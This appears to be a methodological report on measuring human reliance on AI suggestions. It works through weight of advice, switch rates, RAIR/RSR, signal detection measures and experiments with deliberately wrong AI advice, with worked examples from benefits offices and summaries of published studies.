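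Helmer and colleagues use a two-stage model. In the first stage, a person declines the advice (a weight of 0), adopts it (a weight of 1) or compromises. The second stage estimates how far those who compromise move. If officers in 100 care assessments keep their own figure 30 times, adopt the draft figure 20 times and compromise 50 times, with an average weight of 0.6 among the compromises, the overall average is (30 × 0 + 20 × 1 + 50 × 0.6) ÷ 100, or 0.5. The separate figures are more useful to an agency than this average. If adoptions rose from 20 to 60 within a year, the agency should probably investigate, whereas an officer who compromises has at least not copied the draft. The three categories exclude figures that move away from the draft or overshoot it, so an agency would have to count those separately.

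Individuals also differ consistently in how they use advice. In *Strategies for integrating disparate social information*, Molleman, Tump and colleagues (2020) asked 95 people to estimate the number of animals in pictures, then showed them three earlier participants' estimates and asked again. Some participants nearly always compromised, and others never changed their answer. Those who moved further under one arrangement of the estimates also tended to do so under the others, with correlations of at least 0.76. The statistical model fitted better when it allowed people to keep their first estimate, but allowing them to adopt another participant's estimate outright did not reliably improve it. An agency would therefore learn more from the spread of weights across its officers than from one figure for the whole office, provided each officer has enough cases.

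### Estimating one weight from many cases

A regression avoids dividing by the gap in each case. It assumes that

final − initial = *w* × (suggestion − initial) + remainder

and finds the single *w* that makes the sum of the squared remainders as small as possible. Cases with no gap then have no effect on the estimate, and cases with tiny gaps have almost none, because the influence of each case grows with the square of its gap.

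A regression and an average can therefore disagree. Suppose an officer reviews two monthly payments. In one, the draft is 10 euros away from her initial figure and she moves 2 euros toward it (a weight of 0.2). In the other, it is 40 euros away and she moves 32 (a weight of 0.8). The average weight is 0.5, but the regression gives (10 × 2 + 40 × 32) ÷ (10² + 40²), or 0.76.

Liu and Sinchaisri report both calculations for their forecasting experiment.

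| Label on the recommendation | Weight by regression | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

People relied on the city's system most when reliance was calculated by regression, but least when it was calculated by averaging. Both rankings are uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.65 estimate runs from 0.42 to 0.79, and the three labels came with different forecasting tasks in a fixed order. Someone who read only one column could still draw a firm and possibly mistaken conclusion about which adviser people prefer.

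The regression weights are higher because the forecasters moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when it was far from their first guess. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, by contrast, people who saw several opinions heavily discounted those far from their own. Perhaps the forecasters took a large gap as a sign that their first guess was poor, whereas people who see several opinions can dismiss the distant ones as outliers. For an agency, the regression weight better indicates how much money or how many hours of care the suggestions shift, while the average weight better indicates how officers treat a typical case.

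Regression can also estimate the weights of two suggestions at once, which the simple ratio can't. When Liu and Sinchaisri showed participants recommendations from both AI sources, the estimated weights were 0.37 for the city's system, 0.28 for the personal assistant and 0.35 for the participant's own first forecast. An officer who sees both a draft and last year's award is in a similar position. But if the draft nearly always repeats last year's award, regression can't show which of the two she followed.

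### The weight that minimises error

Whether a weight of 0.8 is too high depends on how accurate the officer and the system are. Let *J* be the spread (standard deviation) of the errors in the officer's initial judgments, *A* the spread of the errors in the suggestions, and *r* the correlation between the two sets of errors. Suppose that neither is biased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. A final judgment with weight *w* is (1 − *w*) times the initial judgment plus *w* times the suggestion, and its error mixes the two errors in the same proportions. The variance of the final error is therefore

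*V* = (1 − *w*)²*J*² + *w*²*A*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rJA*

The variance is smallest where its slope with respect to *w* is zero:

−2(1 − *w*)*J*² + 2*wA*² + 2(1 − 2*w*)*rJA* = 0

Solving for *w* gives the best weight:

*w* = (*J*² − *rJA*) ÷ (*J*² + *A*² − 2*rJA*)

If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the formula reduces to *J*² ÷ (*J*² + *A*²), which is the result Bednarik and Schultze derive. In their example, the judge's error variance is three times the adviser's, so the best weight on the advice is 75%. If the officer and the system are equally accurate, the best weight is 50% for any correlation below 1.

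Suppose an officer's first figures for a monthly payment have an error spread of 30 euros and the system's have a spread of 10. If the errors are independent, the best weight is 900 ÷ (900 + 100), or 0.9. The table gives the spread of the final errors, in euros, at several weights.

| Weight of advice | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (keeps her own figure) | 30.0 | 30.0 |
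| 0.37 | 19.3 | 21.0 |
| 0.5 | 15.8 | 18.0 |
| 0.8 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| 1 (copies the suggestion) | 10.0 | 10.0 |

If this officer gave the drafts a weight of 0.37, as people in experiments do with an adviser who is described neutrally, her errors would be about twice as large as at the best weight. If her errors and the system's are independent, a weight of 0.8 does as well as copying every draft. Even at the best weight, including her own judgment reduces the error by only half a euro compared with copying the drafts.

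A shared source of error makes the officer's judgment even less useful. If she and the system work from the same out-of-date income record, their errors will be correlated. Once the correlation exceeds *A* ÷ *J*, which is one third here, the best weight is greater than 1. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 1.07. If the officer's figure is far below the draft, she has probably made a large downward error and the draft probably contains a smaller error in the same direction, so the best estimate is slightly above the draft. Nobody would ask officers to work this way, and the gain over copying the draft is tiny, but the example shows that a weight close to 1 can be too low as well as too high.

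An officer can also have the right average weight without weighting each draft correctly. If she copies nine drafts in ten, chosen at random, and keeps her own figure for the tenth, her average weight is 0.9, but the variance of her errors is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 900, or 180. That is a spread of 13.4 euros, compared with 9.5 if she gave every draft a weight of 0.9 and 10 if she copied every draft.

Officers will rarely know the two error spreads exactly. Bednarik and Schultze examine a judge who overestimates her accuracy relative to the adviser's by a factor of three. In the payment example, she would give the draft a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.9, and her error spread would be 10.6 euros, which is a little worse than copying the draft but much better than simple averaging. If she and the system were equally accurate, the same overconfidence would make her do worse than averaging. Bednarik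 and Schultze also calculate that averaging beats choosing the better source unless one error variance is more than three times the other, and in this example it is nine times the other.

Bias also changes the best weight. Suppose the system's payments are on average 20 euros too high, while the officer's remain unbiased and the errors are still independent around these averages. The squared bias of 400 adds to the system's error variance of 100, so the best weight falls to 900 ÷ (900 + 500), or 0.64. An agency that knew about the bias would do better to subtract 20 euros from every draft.

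### Comparing actual weights with better ones

Few studies allow a direct comparison between the weight people gave advice and the best weight, but several suggest that people gave too little. In the animal-counting task, a participant who treated her own estimate and the three others as equally good would have moved 75% of the way to the others' average. Molleman and colleagues found that participants moved only 28% to 42% of the way on average, depending on how the three estimates were spread. Most participants had no reason to trust themselves that much more than three others doing the same task, though equal weighting isn't necessarily best, since some people count better than others.

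The difficulty seems to come from having one's own estimate. When the same participants saw four other people's estimates without seeing the picture, their answers were close to the average of the four. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) similarly reports that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's, even with identical feedback about past accuracy. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) argue that an existing opinion biases how people weigh advice. If so, this is another reason why experiments that ask for an initial judgment may understate how much suggestions influence people in an office that never asks for one.

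In Liu and Sinchaisri's last set of rounds, each participant saw two ordinary AI recommendations once. The simple average of the two recommendations had a mean error of 25.0, while participants' final forecasts had a mean error of 30.3. Participants would have done better, on average, to discard their first forecast and use the midpoint of the recommendations. This comparison uses only one round from each of the 69 participants, and the researchers had chosen the recommendations in advance, so it is weak evidence of how good real systems are.

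In the apartment experiments, the best weight to give the model's predictions varied widely between apartments. In the first experiment, participants who had the model's help predicted the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately than participants without it, but less accurately than the model alone. On average, they would have done better to copy its predictions. For a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced, participants with the model did worse than those without it because they corrected only part of its error.

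In the fourth experiment, a message pointing out an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms led participants to move further from the model's excessive price. Similarly, a care officer might be right to follow most drafts almost exactly but disregard the one for a claimant whose daughter has just moved out. Her average weight of advice across her caseload might still be 0.9, the same as that of a colleague who moves nine tenths of the way to every draft, including that one.

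## Switch rates and their division by correctness

For grant-or-refuse decisions, the counterpart of weight of advice is the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the reviewer changes to the suggestion:

switch rate = initial disagreements in which the reviewer changes to the suggestion ÷ all initial disagreements

In each of Offices A and C, reviewers initially disagree with the suggestion in 200 cases and switch in 138, so the switch rate is 69%. In Office B, it is 100%.

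The switch rate leaves out initial agreements because they give the reviewer nothing to change. The agreement rate includes these cases, and they dilute any change in behaviour. As long as reviewers keep every answer that the suggestion confirms,

agreement rate = initial agreement + initial disagreement × switch rate

Office A's agreement rate is 80% + 20% × 69%, or 93.8%. If its switch rate dropped by 20 points to 49%, its agreement rate would drop by only four points, to 89.8%.

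*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) defines the switch rate this way and reports it alongside the agreement rate. In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether speed-dating participants would want to see their dates again, then saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. The researchers told some of them that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data and told the others nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions, but people followed them more often when the claimed accuracy was high. The claimed accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switch rates and 3.6% of the variation in agreement rates.

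Halfway through, participants learned that the model had been right 80% of the time so far, and the claim then mattered less (1.4% and 0.7%). The researchers compared the groups in pairs for this second half and found five significant differences in switch rates but none in agreement rates. Someone who looked only at agreement could have missed the claim's remaining effect.

Every group received the same predictions, so the higher switch rates reflected a greater willingness to defer, not better advice. Switch rates do not measure whether deferring was wise.

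### Dividing switches by who was right

Offices A and C have the same switch rate, but 126 of Office A's switches corrected a mistake, compared with 97 of Office C's. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022) proposed measuring appropriate reliance on two dimensions, one for correct advice and one for incorrect advice. Schemmer and colleagues define them as follows:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the reviewer is initially wrong and switches to a correct suggestion ÷ all cases in which the reviewer is initially wrong and the suggestion is right

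relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the reviewer is initially right and holds firm against a wrong suggestion ÷ all cases in which the reviewer is initially right and the suggestion is wrong

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 138 ÷ 200 = 69% | 200 ÷ 200 = 100% | 138 ÷ 200 = 69% |
| RAIR | 126 ÷ 140 = 90% | 140 ÷ 140 = 100% | 97 ÷ 140 = 69% |
| RSR | 48 ÷ 60 = 80% | 0 ÷ 60 = 0% | 19 ÷ 60 = 32% |

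Neither measure is very informative without the other. Office B has a perfect RAIR because its reviewers always switch, and reviewers who never switched would have a perfect RSR. Reviewers who switched at random in 69% of disagreements would have, on average, a RAIR of 69% and an RSR of 31%, which are almost exactly Office C's figures. In general, random switching gives a RAIR and an RSR that add up to about 100%. The sum is 170% in Office A, 100% in Office B and 101% in Office C.

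Office C's overrides are nevertheless right 31% of the time, while overriding at random across all 1,000 cases would be right only 10% of the time. This advantage comes from the reviewers' initial judgments. The suggestion is wrong in 60 of the 200 cases where they disagree with it, so overriding at random within those cases would be right 30% of the time. Office C's reviewers are useful for noticing that a suggestion may be wrong, but they are no better than chance at deciding which disagreements to concede.

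In the hotel-review experiment, the group without explanations had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%, which means that participants gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they accepted correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants may simply have been reluctant to switch. The group with explanations accepted correct advice 38.9% of the time and wrong advice 30.6% of the time. The increase in acceptance of wrong advice was not significant (p = 0.54), so the explanations may have helped people choose a little better.

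Switch rates from different systems are also hard to compare because they depend on how often the suggestion is right when the reviewer disagrees with it. Suppose Office A's reviewers kept their RAIR of 90% and RSR of 80%, but the suggestion was right in only 60 of the 200 disagreements and the reviewer was right in the other 140. The reviewers would switch in 54 + 28 = 82 cases, and their switch rate would fall from 69% to 41%, although they were just as good at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

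### Accuracy within initial disagreements

With two measures, it isn't always clear which office is doing better, as when one has a RAIR of 95% and an RSR of 40%, and another has 75% and 80%. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) also reports a single figure, accuracy within initial disagreements, which is the share of final decisions that are right among the cases in which the person and the system initially disagreed.

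If the suggestion is right in 140 of 200 disagreements and the reviewer in the other 60, the office with the higher RAIR gets 133 + 24 = 157 cases right (78.5%), and the other office gets 105 + 48 = 153 (76.5%). If the reviewer is right in 140 and the suggestion in 60, the office with the higher RAIR gets 56.5% right and the other gets 78.5%. Which pair of scores is better therefore depends on who is usually right when the reviewer and the suggestion disagree, and accuracy within disagreements takes this into account.

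Reviewers' final answers are correct in 87% of disagreements in Office A (174 of 200), 70% in Office B (140) and 58% in Office C (116). Reviewers who never switched would score 30%. Neither Office B's nor Office C's reviewers distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones better than chance, but Office B scores higher because its reviewers switch more often and the suggestion is right in most disagreements.

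Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when people outperform both the system and their own unaided judgment. In all three offices, useful switches outnumber harmful ones, so reviewers do better than they would alone, but only Office A's reviewers also outperform the system. Neither group in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment outperformed the system.

This standard evaluates results, whereas RAIR and RSR describe how people use advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) argues for separating the two because the same tendency can help or hurt depending on the advice. For example, a reviewer who resists suggestions does well while the system is faulty and badly after it is repaired.

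### Too few cases to judge a reviewer

RSR depends on cases in which the suggestion was wrong and the reviewer was initially right, and an accurate system produces few of them. Office A has 60 in 1,000, so the 95% confidence interval for its RSR of 80% is about 68% to 88%. If ten reviewers share the workload equally, each has about six such cases. A reviewer who keeps a correct answer 80% of the time in the long run has a 10% chance of keeping it in three or fewer of the six, and one who keeps it only half the time has an 11% chance of keeping it in at least five. A supervisor who ranked reviewers by these scores would often get the order wrong.

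Accuracy within disagreements is steadier because it uses all 20 of a reviewer's disagreements, but it no longer shows which kind of mistake she makes. Experimenters make up for the shortage by supplying more wrong advice. In the hotel-review experiment, the classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of its predictions were wrong. People may treat advice that is wrong half the time differently from advice that is nearly always right.

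He and colleagues had even fewer cases per person. Their 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw an AI system's advice and answered again. In each batch of six questions, the advice was correct for four and wrong for two, so a participant's RSR for one batch was based on at most two cases. After each batch, participants estimated how many questions they had answered correctly. The researchers used the first batch to compare people who underestimated, accurately estimated or overestimated their own performance.

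| | Underrated themselves | Accurate | Overrated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Agreement rate | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| Switch rate | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| RAIR | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| RSR | 67% | 41% | 27% |
| Accuracy within initial disagreements | 65% | 53% | 28% |

He et al. conclude that people who overrate their competence rely too little on AI advice. Like Offices A and C, the other two groups have nearly the same agreement and switch rates but very different RSR. Someone who saw only the agreement and switch rates would think the two groups used the advice in the same way.

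The comparison is weaker than it looks because the study sorted people by subtracting their actual score from their guess. Giving up a correct answer lowered a person's score, which made them more likely to be classed as overrating themselves. This may explain the odd figures in the last column, where people accepted correct advice 27% of the time and wrong advice 73%. It seems unlikely that they preferred bad advice. The three RSR averages have standard deviations between 0.43 and 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1, so most individual scores must have been 0 or 1.

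Some participants then worked through a tutorial with correct answers and explanations. In the next batch, RSR fell from 72% to 30% among those who had underrated themselves and rose from 29% to 52% among those who had overrated themselves. He and colleagues suspect that the tutorial made the first group wrongly believe they were better than the system. But people selected for an unusually good or bad batch tend to score closer to average on the next one anyway. With so few questions, this could account for much of the change.

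### When both are wrong but disagree

When there are more than two possible answers, a person's initial answer and the suggestion can differ and both be wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' formulas leave these cases out, but other researchers include them.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two five-option logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. If a participant first chose a wrong LSAT option and the advice recommended a different wrong one, Bo and colleagues counted switching as overreliance and keeping the first answer as correct self-reliance, because the advice could not have helped.

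This choice can change the result considerably. Suppose reviewers are right and the suggestion is wrong in 60 cases, and reviewers keep their answer in 48 of them. In another 40 cases, both are wrong with different answers, and reviewers keep their answer in 10. Schemmer and colleagues' definition gives an RSR of 48 ÷ 60, or 80%, while Bo and colleagues' gives 58 ÷ 100, or 58%. The experiments by Bo and colleagues and by He and colleagues both used logic questions, but their RSR values are not directly comparable.

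Bo and colleagues tested three ways of presenting advice against plain advice with an explanation. One added a reminder to verify the information, another highlighted words that the model had generated with low probability, and the third gave the reasoning without stating the answer. On the LSAT questions, they found:

| | Plain advice | Reminder | Highlighting | Answer unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
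| Followed helpful advice (RAIR) | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Rejected unhelpful advice (RSR) | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Rate of following helpful advice ÷ rate of following unhelpful advice | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 means that people follow helpful and unhelpful advice equally often. All three interventions produced a higher ratio than plain advice, but the increase was significant only for the reminder (p = 0.04). The researchers made nine comparisons on this task alone, so one significant result could easily be due to chance, and the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for the jar estimates. Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated each significantly increased rejection of unhelpful advice. Acceptance of helpful advice also fell in both groups, though not significantly. An agency that used either measure and tracked only accepted errors might not notice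 that its staff were also rejecting more good suggestions.

The jar estimates also needed a threshold for how far someone must move towards the advice before it counts as reliance. In the plain-advice group, counting any movement gave a RAIR of 91% and an RSR of 15%. When only moves of more than half the gap counted, the figures were 80% and 39%, and when only near-complete adoption counted, they were 47% and 68%. Participants seem extremely compliant or fairly independent depending on the threshold, so for amounts of money or hours of care, weight of advice is usually the better measure.

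These percentages describe a past experiment, in which the advice came from a 2024 model and the researchers deliberately made half of the LSAT advice wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a newer experiment, which used a puzzle task called RAVEN. Participants who saw explanations from a language model agreed with 84.2% of correct predictions and recovered from 16.2% of wrong ones. Those who instead saw the system's predicted probability agreed with 75.8% of correct predictions and recovered from 37.5% of wrong ones. But the differences among the four kinds of support were not statistically significant for agreement (p = 0.21) or recovery (p = 0.055), so this is at most a hint that showing probabilities helps people catch errors.

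Older studies don't show any more clearly which aids work. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect.

### How the first answer affects the second

All these measures require an initial judgment, which people may then want to defend. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that this anchoring could help explain the low RAIR in their experiment. They also cite research suggesting that deciding alone first can reduce overreliance. Bo and colleagues used two stages partly to make paid online participants engage with the questions, and they acknowledge that this design is itself a way to discourage automatic acceptance.

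Payment can distort the second answer too. Bo and colleagues paid a bonus for a correct answer at each stage, and they note that participants might have hedged. Someone torn between two options could choose one before seeing the advice and the other afterwards, to secure a bonus if either was right. If the second choice matched the advice, the researchers would count a switch even though the advice had not persuaded the participant.

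Schemmer and colleagues accept that their measurement only approximates real behaviour. It is safer for comparing groups than for estimating how much people rely on suggestions in ordinary work. If two groups both answer before seeing the suggestion and only one sees explanations, anchoring probably affects both, so a difference between them is still some evidence of the explanations' effect.

Repeated use of the system may also influence people's initial judgments. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant judged 60 cases with help from a model trained on equal numbers of the three diseases and 60 with help from one trained mostly on dengue cases. The researchers selected cases so that each model was right half the time.

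| | Balanced model | Dengue-heavy model |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 55% | 12% |
| RSR | 58% | 75% |

People accepted the dengue-heavy model's wrong advice 25% of the time and its correct advice only 12% of the time, so the higher RSR alone doesn't show that they were more alert to its errors. Von Felten and colleagues think that some participants noticed the model's bias and stopped relying on it. The instructions may also have contributed. They described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe, but the cases shown with this model included a disproportionate number of dengue patients. Given what participants knew, rejecting a dengue diagnosis was often sensible, even when the diagnosis was correct. An agency could make the same mistake by testing its staff on claims that include far more fraud than they normally see.

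The researchers also sorted participants into types, and called those with both a RAIR and an RSR above 33% "collaborative". Twenty participants qualified with the balanced model and none with the dengue-heavy one. This threshold is low, because someone who tossed a coin at every disagreement would score about 50% on both measures.

As participants worked through the cases with the dengue-heavy model, they increasingly chose dengue before seeing its suggestion, apparently because some of them had absorbed its bias. When a participant makes the model's error before seeing its suggestion, the case counts as an initial agreement instead of a disagreement, so the switch rate, RAIR, RSR and accuracy within disagreements all leave the error out.

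Suppose Office A's reviewers gradually start making some of the same mistakes as the system. Of the 60 cases where only the reviewer used to be right, 30 become shared errors. In the other 30, reviewers still keep their correct answer 80% of the time (24 cases), and nothing else changes. RSR stays at 80% and RAIR at 90%. Accuracy within disagreements rises slightly, from 87% to 88% (150 of 170). But the office now gets 760 + 126 + 24 = 910 cases right instead of 934. It would notice the decline only if it counted every wrong suggestion its reviewers accepted, including those they had agreed with from the start.

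## Agreement when the suggestion is wrong

Counting every wrong suggestion a reviewer accepts, whatever she first thought, gives a simple rate:

agreement when wrong = wrong suggestions the reviewer accepts ÷ all wrong suggestions

The mirror measure, for underreliance, counts the correct suggestions she turns down:

rejection when right = correct suggestions the reviewer overrides ÷ all correct suggestions

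The system in the three benefits offices makes 100 wrong suggestions and 900 correct ones. Office A's reviewers accept 52 of the wrong ones. They agreed with 40 of these from the start and switched to the other 12.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when wrong | 52 ÷ 100 = 52% | 100 ÷ 100 = 100% | 81 ÷ 100 = 81% |
| Rejection when right | 14 ÷ 900 = 1.6% | 0 ÷ 900 = 0% | 43 ÷ 900 = 4.8% |

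Reviewers who overrode every suggestion would score perfectly on the first measure, so it should be reported with the second. A small percentage on the second measure can still mean many errors because there are so many correct suggestions. In Office C, 4.8% represents 43 claims in which reviewers wrongly overrode a correct suggestion.

Neither measure requires an initial judgment, so both reflect errors that staff have learned from the system. If Office A's reviewers learn 30 of the system's errors, as in the earlier example, their rate of agreement with wrong suggestions rises from 52% to 76%.

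### Errors the reviewers would have made anyway

Office A's reviewers accepted 52% of the wrong suggestions, but they would have got 40 of those 100 cases wrong without the suggestions. The suggestions therefore added only 12 errors in Office A, compared with 60 in Office B and 41 in Office C. The raw figure overstates how much the system influenced Office A and obscures how much the offices differ. Office C accepts about 1.6 times as many wrong suggestions as Office A, but the suggestions cause more than three times as many errors there.

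The same correction applies to the correct suggestions. The reviewers alone would have got 140 of those 900 cases wrong.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors where the suggestion is wrong: alone → with suggestions | 40 → 52 | 40 → 100 | 40 → 81 |
| Errors where the suggestion is right: alone → with suggestions | 140 → 14 | 140 → 0 | 140 → 43 |
| Errors added | 12 | 60 | 41 |
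| Errors avoided | 126 | 140 | 97 |
| Net gain in right decisions | 114 | 80 | 56 |

The unaided error rate used for comparison has to come from the same claims. Without suggestions, reviewers in the three offices are wrong on 18% of all claims, but on 40% of the claims that the system also gets wrong. Subtracting 18% from Office A's 52% would attribute 34 percentage points of error to the suggestions instead of 12.

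When there are more than two possible answers, the analyst should subtract only the cases in which the reviewer would have made the same error without the suggestion. Suppose a draft wrongly proposes 30 hours of care and the officer signs it. If she would have written 12 hours on her own, which is also wrong, the draft still caused her to approve 30.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 discharge notes drafted by a language model, six of which left something out. Six physicians had also written notes for the same six cases without a draft, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item as the model's draft. Even if the physicians had repeated the draft's omission in all 36 notes when given one, they would have made only 15 more omissions than they did unaided. The researchers take the 21 omissions as a sign that the missing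 items were not critical to safety, but this is a weak inference because physicians can forget important things too.

Staff who have used a system for a long time make a poor baseline. In the example of absorbed errors, Office A's reviewers accept 76 wrong suggestions, and their initial judgments are now wrong in 70 of those cases. The excess appears to have fallen from 12 to 6, but it has risen to 36 when measured against what the reviewers would have decided before they knew the system.

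### The reviewer as a detector of wrong suggestions

Signal detection theory separates how well an observer can tell a signal from noise and how readily the observer reports one. A radar operator who reports every flicker will miss no aircraft, even if she can't tell aircraft from noise. Here the signal is a wrong suggestion and the report is an override. Office A's reviewers override 48% of wrong suggestions and 1.6% of correct ones, and Office C's override 19% and 4.8%. Office A does better on both counts, which is enough to rank the two, but the theory is useful for predicting what would happen if a manager told either office to override more.

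In the simplest version, each suggestion arouses some degree of doubt in the reviewer, and she overrides when the doubt passes a threshold. Doubt about correct suggestions varies from case to case along a bell curve. Doubt about wrong suggestions follows a second curve of the same width, centred higher. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The threshold, written *c*, is the reviewer's cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the centres. If *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share *p* of the area below it, then:

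*d*′ = *z*(share of wrong suggestions overridden) − *z*(share of correct suggestions overridden)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(share of wrong suggestions overridden) + *z*(share of correct suggestions overridden)]

For Office A, *z*(0.48) is −0.05 and *z*(0.0156) is −2.16, so sensitivity is 2.1 and the threshold is 1.1. For Office C, the corresponding values are −0.88 and −1.67, so sensitivity is 0.8 and the threshold is 1.3. Office B's sensitivity and threshold are undefined because its reviewers never override.

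Sensitivity can also be expressed as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong suggestion arouses more doubt than a randomly chosen correct one. Under this model, that probability, called the area under the curve (AUC), is 93% in Office A and 71% in Office C, compared with 50% for guessing.

Both thresholds are well above zero, so both offices are reluctant to override. Office C's poor record comes mostly from its low sensitivity, but a manager who saw it accept 81 of 100 wrong suggestions might conclude that its staff were too timid. The table shows what the model predicts if each office keeps its sensitivity and changes only its threshold. At present, Office A overrides 48 of 100 wrong suggestions and Office C overrides 19.

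| Wrong suggestions overridden (of 100) | Office A: correct ones overridden | Office A: right decisions | Office C: correct ones overridden | Office C: right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 910 | 17 | 893 |
| 19 | 1 | 918 | 43 | 876 |
| 38 | 7 | 931 | 123 | 815 |
| 48 | 14 | 934 | 181 | 767 |
| 70 | 51 | 919 | 356 | 614 |

If Office C's reviewers doubled the number of wrong suggestions they caught, they would also overturn 80 more correct ones. They would then get 815 cases right, fewer than the 820 they would get right without the system. More overriding would also reduce Office A's accuracy, though by much less. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical lowers their threshold for overriding but doesn't move the two curves apart. To do that, they need something that helps them tell bad suggestions from good ones, such as a current income record or time to read the file.

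How reviewers handle disagreement can change their sensitivity. If the reviewers in these offices entered their initial judgments, they would override 60 wrong suggestions and 140 correct ones, for a sensitivity of about 1.3. Office A's second look at the disputed cases raises this to 2.1. In Office C, sensitivity falls to 0.8 because reviewers give way to the suggestions more or less at random. If they had given way where their doubts were weakest, they could have caught about 34 wrong suggestions instead of 19 while overturning the same 43 correct ones.

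All of this assumes two bell curves of equal width. A single pair of override rates can't test that assumption, but reviewers' confidence ratings could, because they show what would happen at several thresholds.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers often mix deliberately wrong suggestions with sound ones and count how many of the wrong ones people catch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

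The physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores average all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

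No group in this trial worked without advice, so it is hard to tell how many errors the advice caused. Office A's reviewers get 48 of the 100 claims right when the benefits system gives a wrong suggestion. If the system had given the correct suggestion instead, they would have kept the 60 answers they get right unaided and corrected 90% of the 40 they get wrong, for a total of 96. A trial that compared wrong with correct suggestions would therefore find a gap of 48 points, or 48 claims. The wrong suggestions misled reviewers on only 12 of those claims. On the other 36, reviewers were already wrong and missed out on help.

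The best-known experiment of this kind, by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, has the same gap. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The suggested category, on a standard scale called BI-RADS, was correct for the first ten mammograms, to build confidence, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

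| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

BI-RADS has several categories, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category. The inexperienced readers therefore agreed with wrong suggestions at most 80.2% of the time. But if the suggestions had no effect, these readers would have misjudged four out of five of the same mammograms unaided, which is hard to believe of radiologists. The suggestions probably misled many of them, though it is impossible to say exactly how many.

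Another simulated diagnostic study, with 223 healthcare professionals, did have a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong recommendations pushed their accuracy significantly below it, and that correct recommendations raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. A tenfold rise in probability is possible only if baseline accuracy was 10% or less, so the figure is probably an odds ratio. Someone who is right 60% of the time has odds of 3 to 2. Ten times those odds is 15 to 1, or a probability of about 94%.

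Doctors don't always accept wrong suggestions so readily. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini analyse the endoscopy, X-ray, ECG and MRI studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis before they saw the system's. They use "misuse" only for cases in which a clinician gives up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion, the same kind of error as the 12, 60 and 41 added errors in the benefits offices. Their index of automation bias compares these cases with those in which the clinician kept a correct diagnosis despite a wrong suggestion. The index is the logarithm of the ratio between the odds of the two patterns, so a positive value means that misuse is more common. Office A would score −1.4 and Office C 0.8.

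All six sets of results in *Calibrating Reliance* were negative, between −1.2 and −2.1. The paper gives the pooled value as −1.5 in one place and −1.83 in another, but either way, clinicians who started out right mostly stayed right. Cabitza and his co-authors consider the neglect of good advice the bigger problem in these studies. The results may differ from those of the mammography experiment partly because these clinicians gave a diagnosis first.

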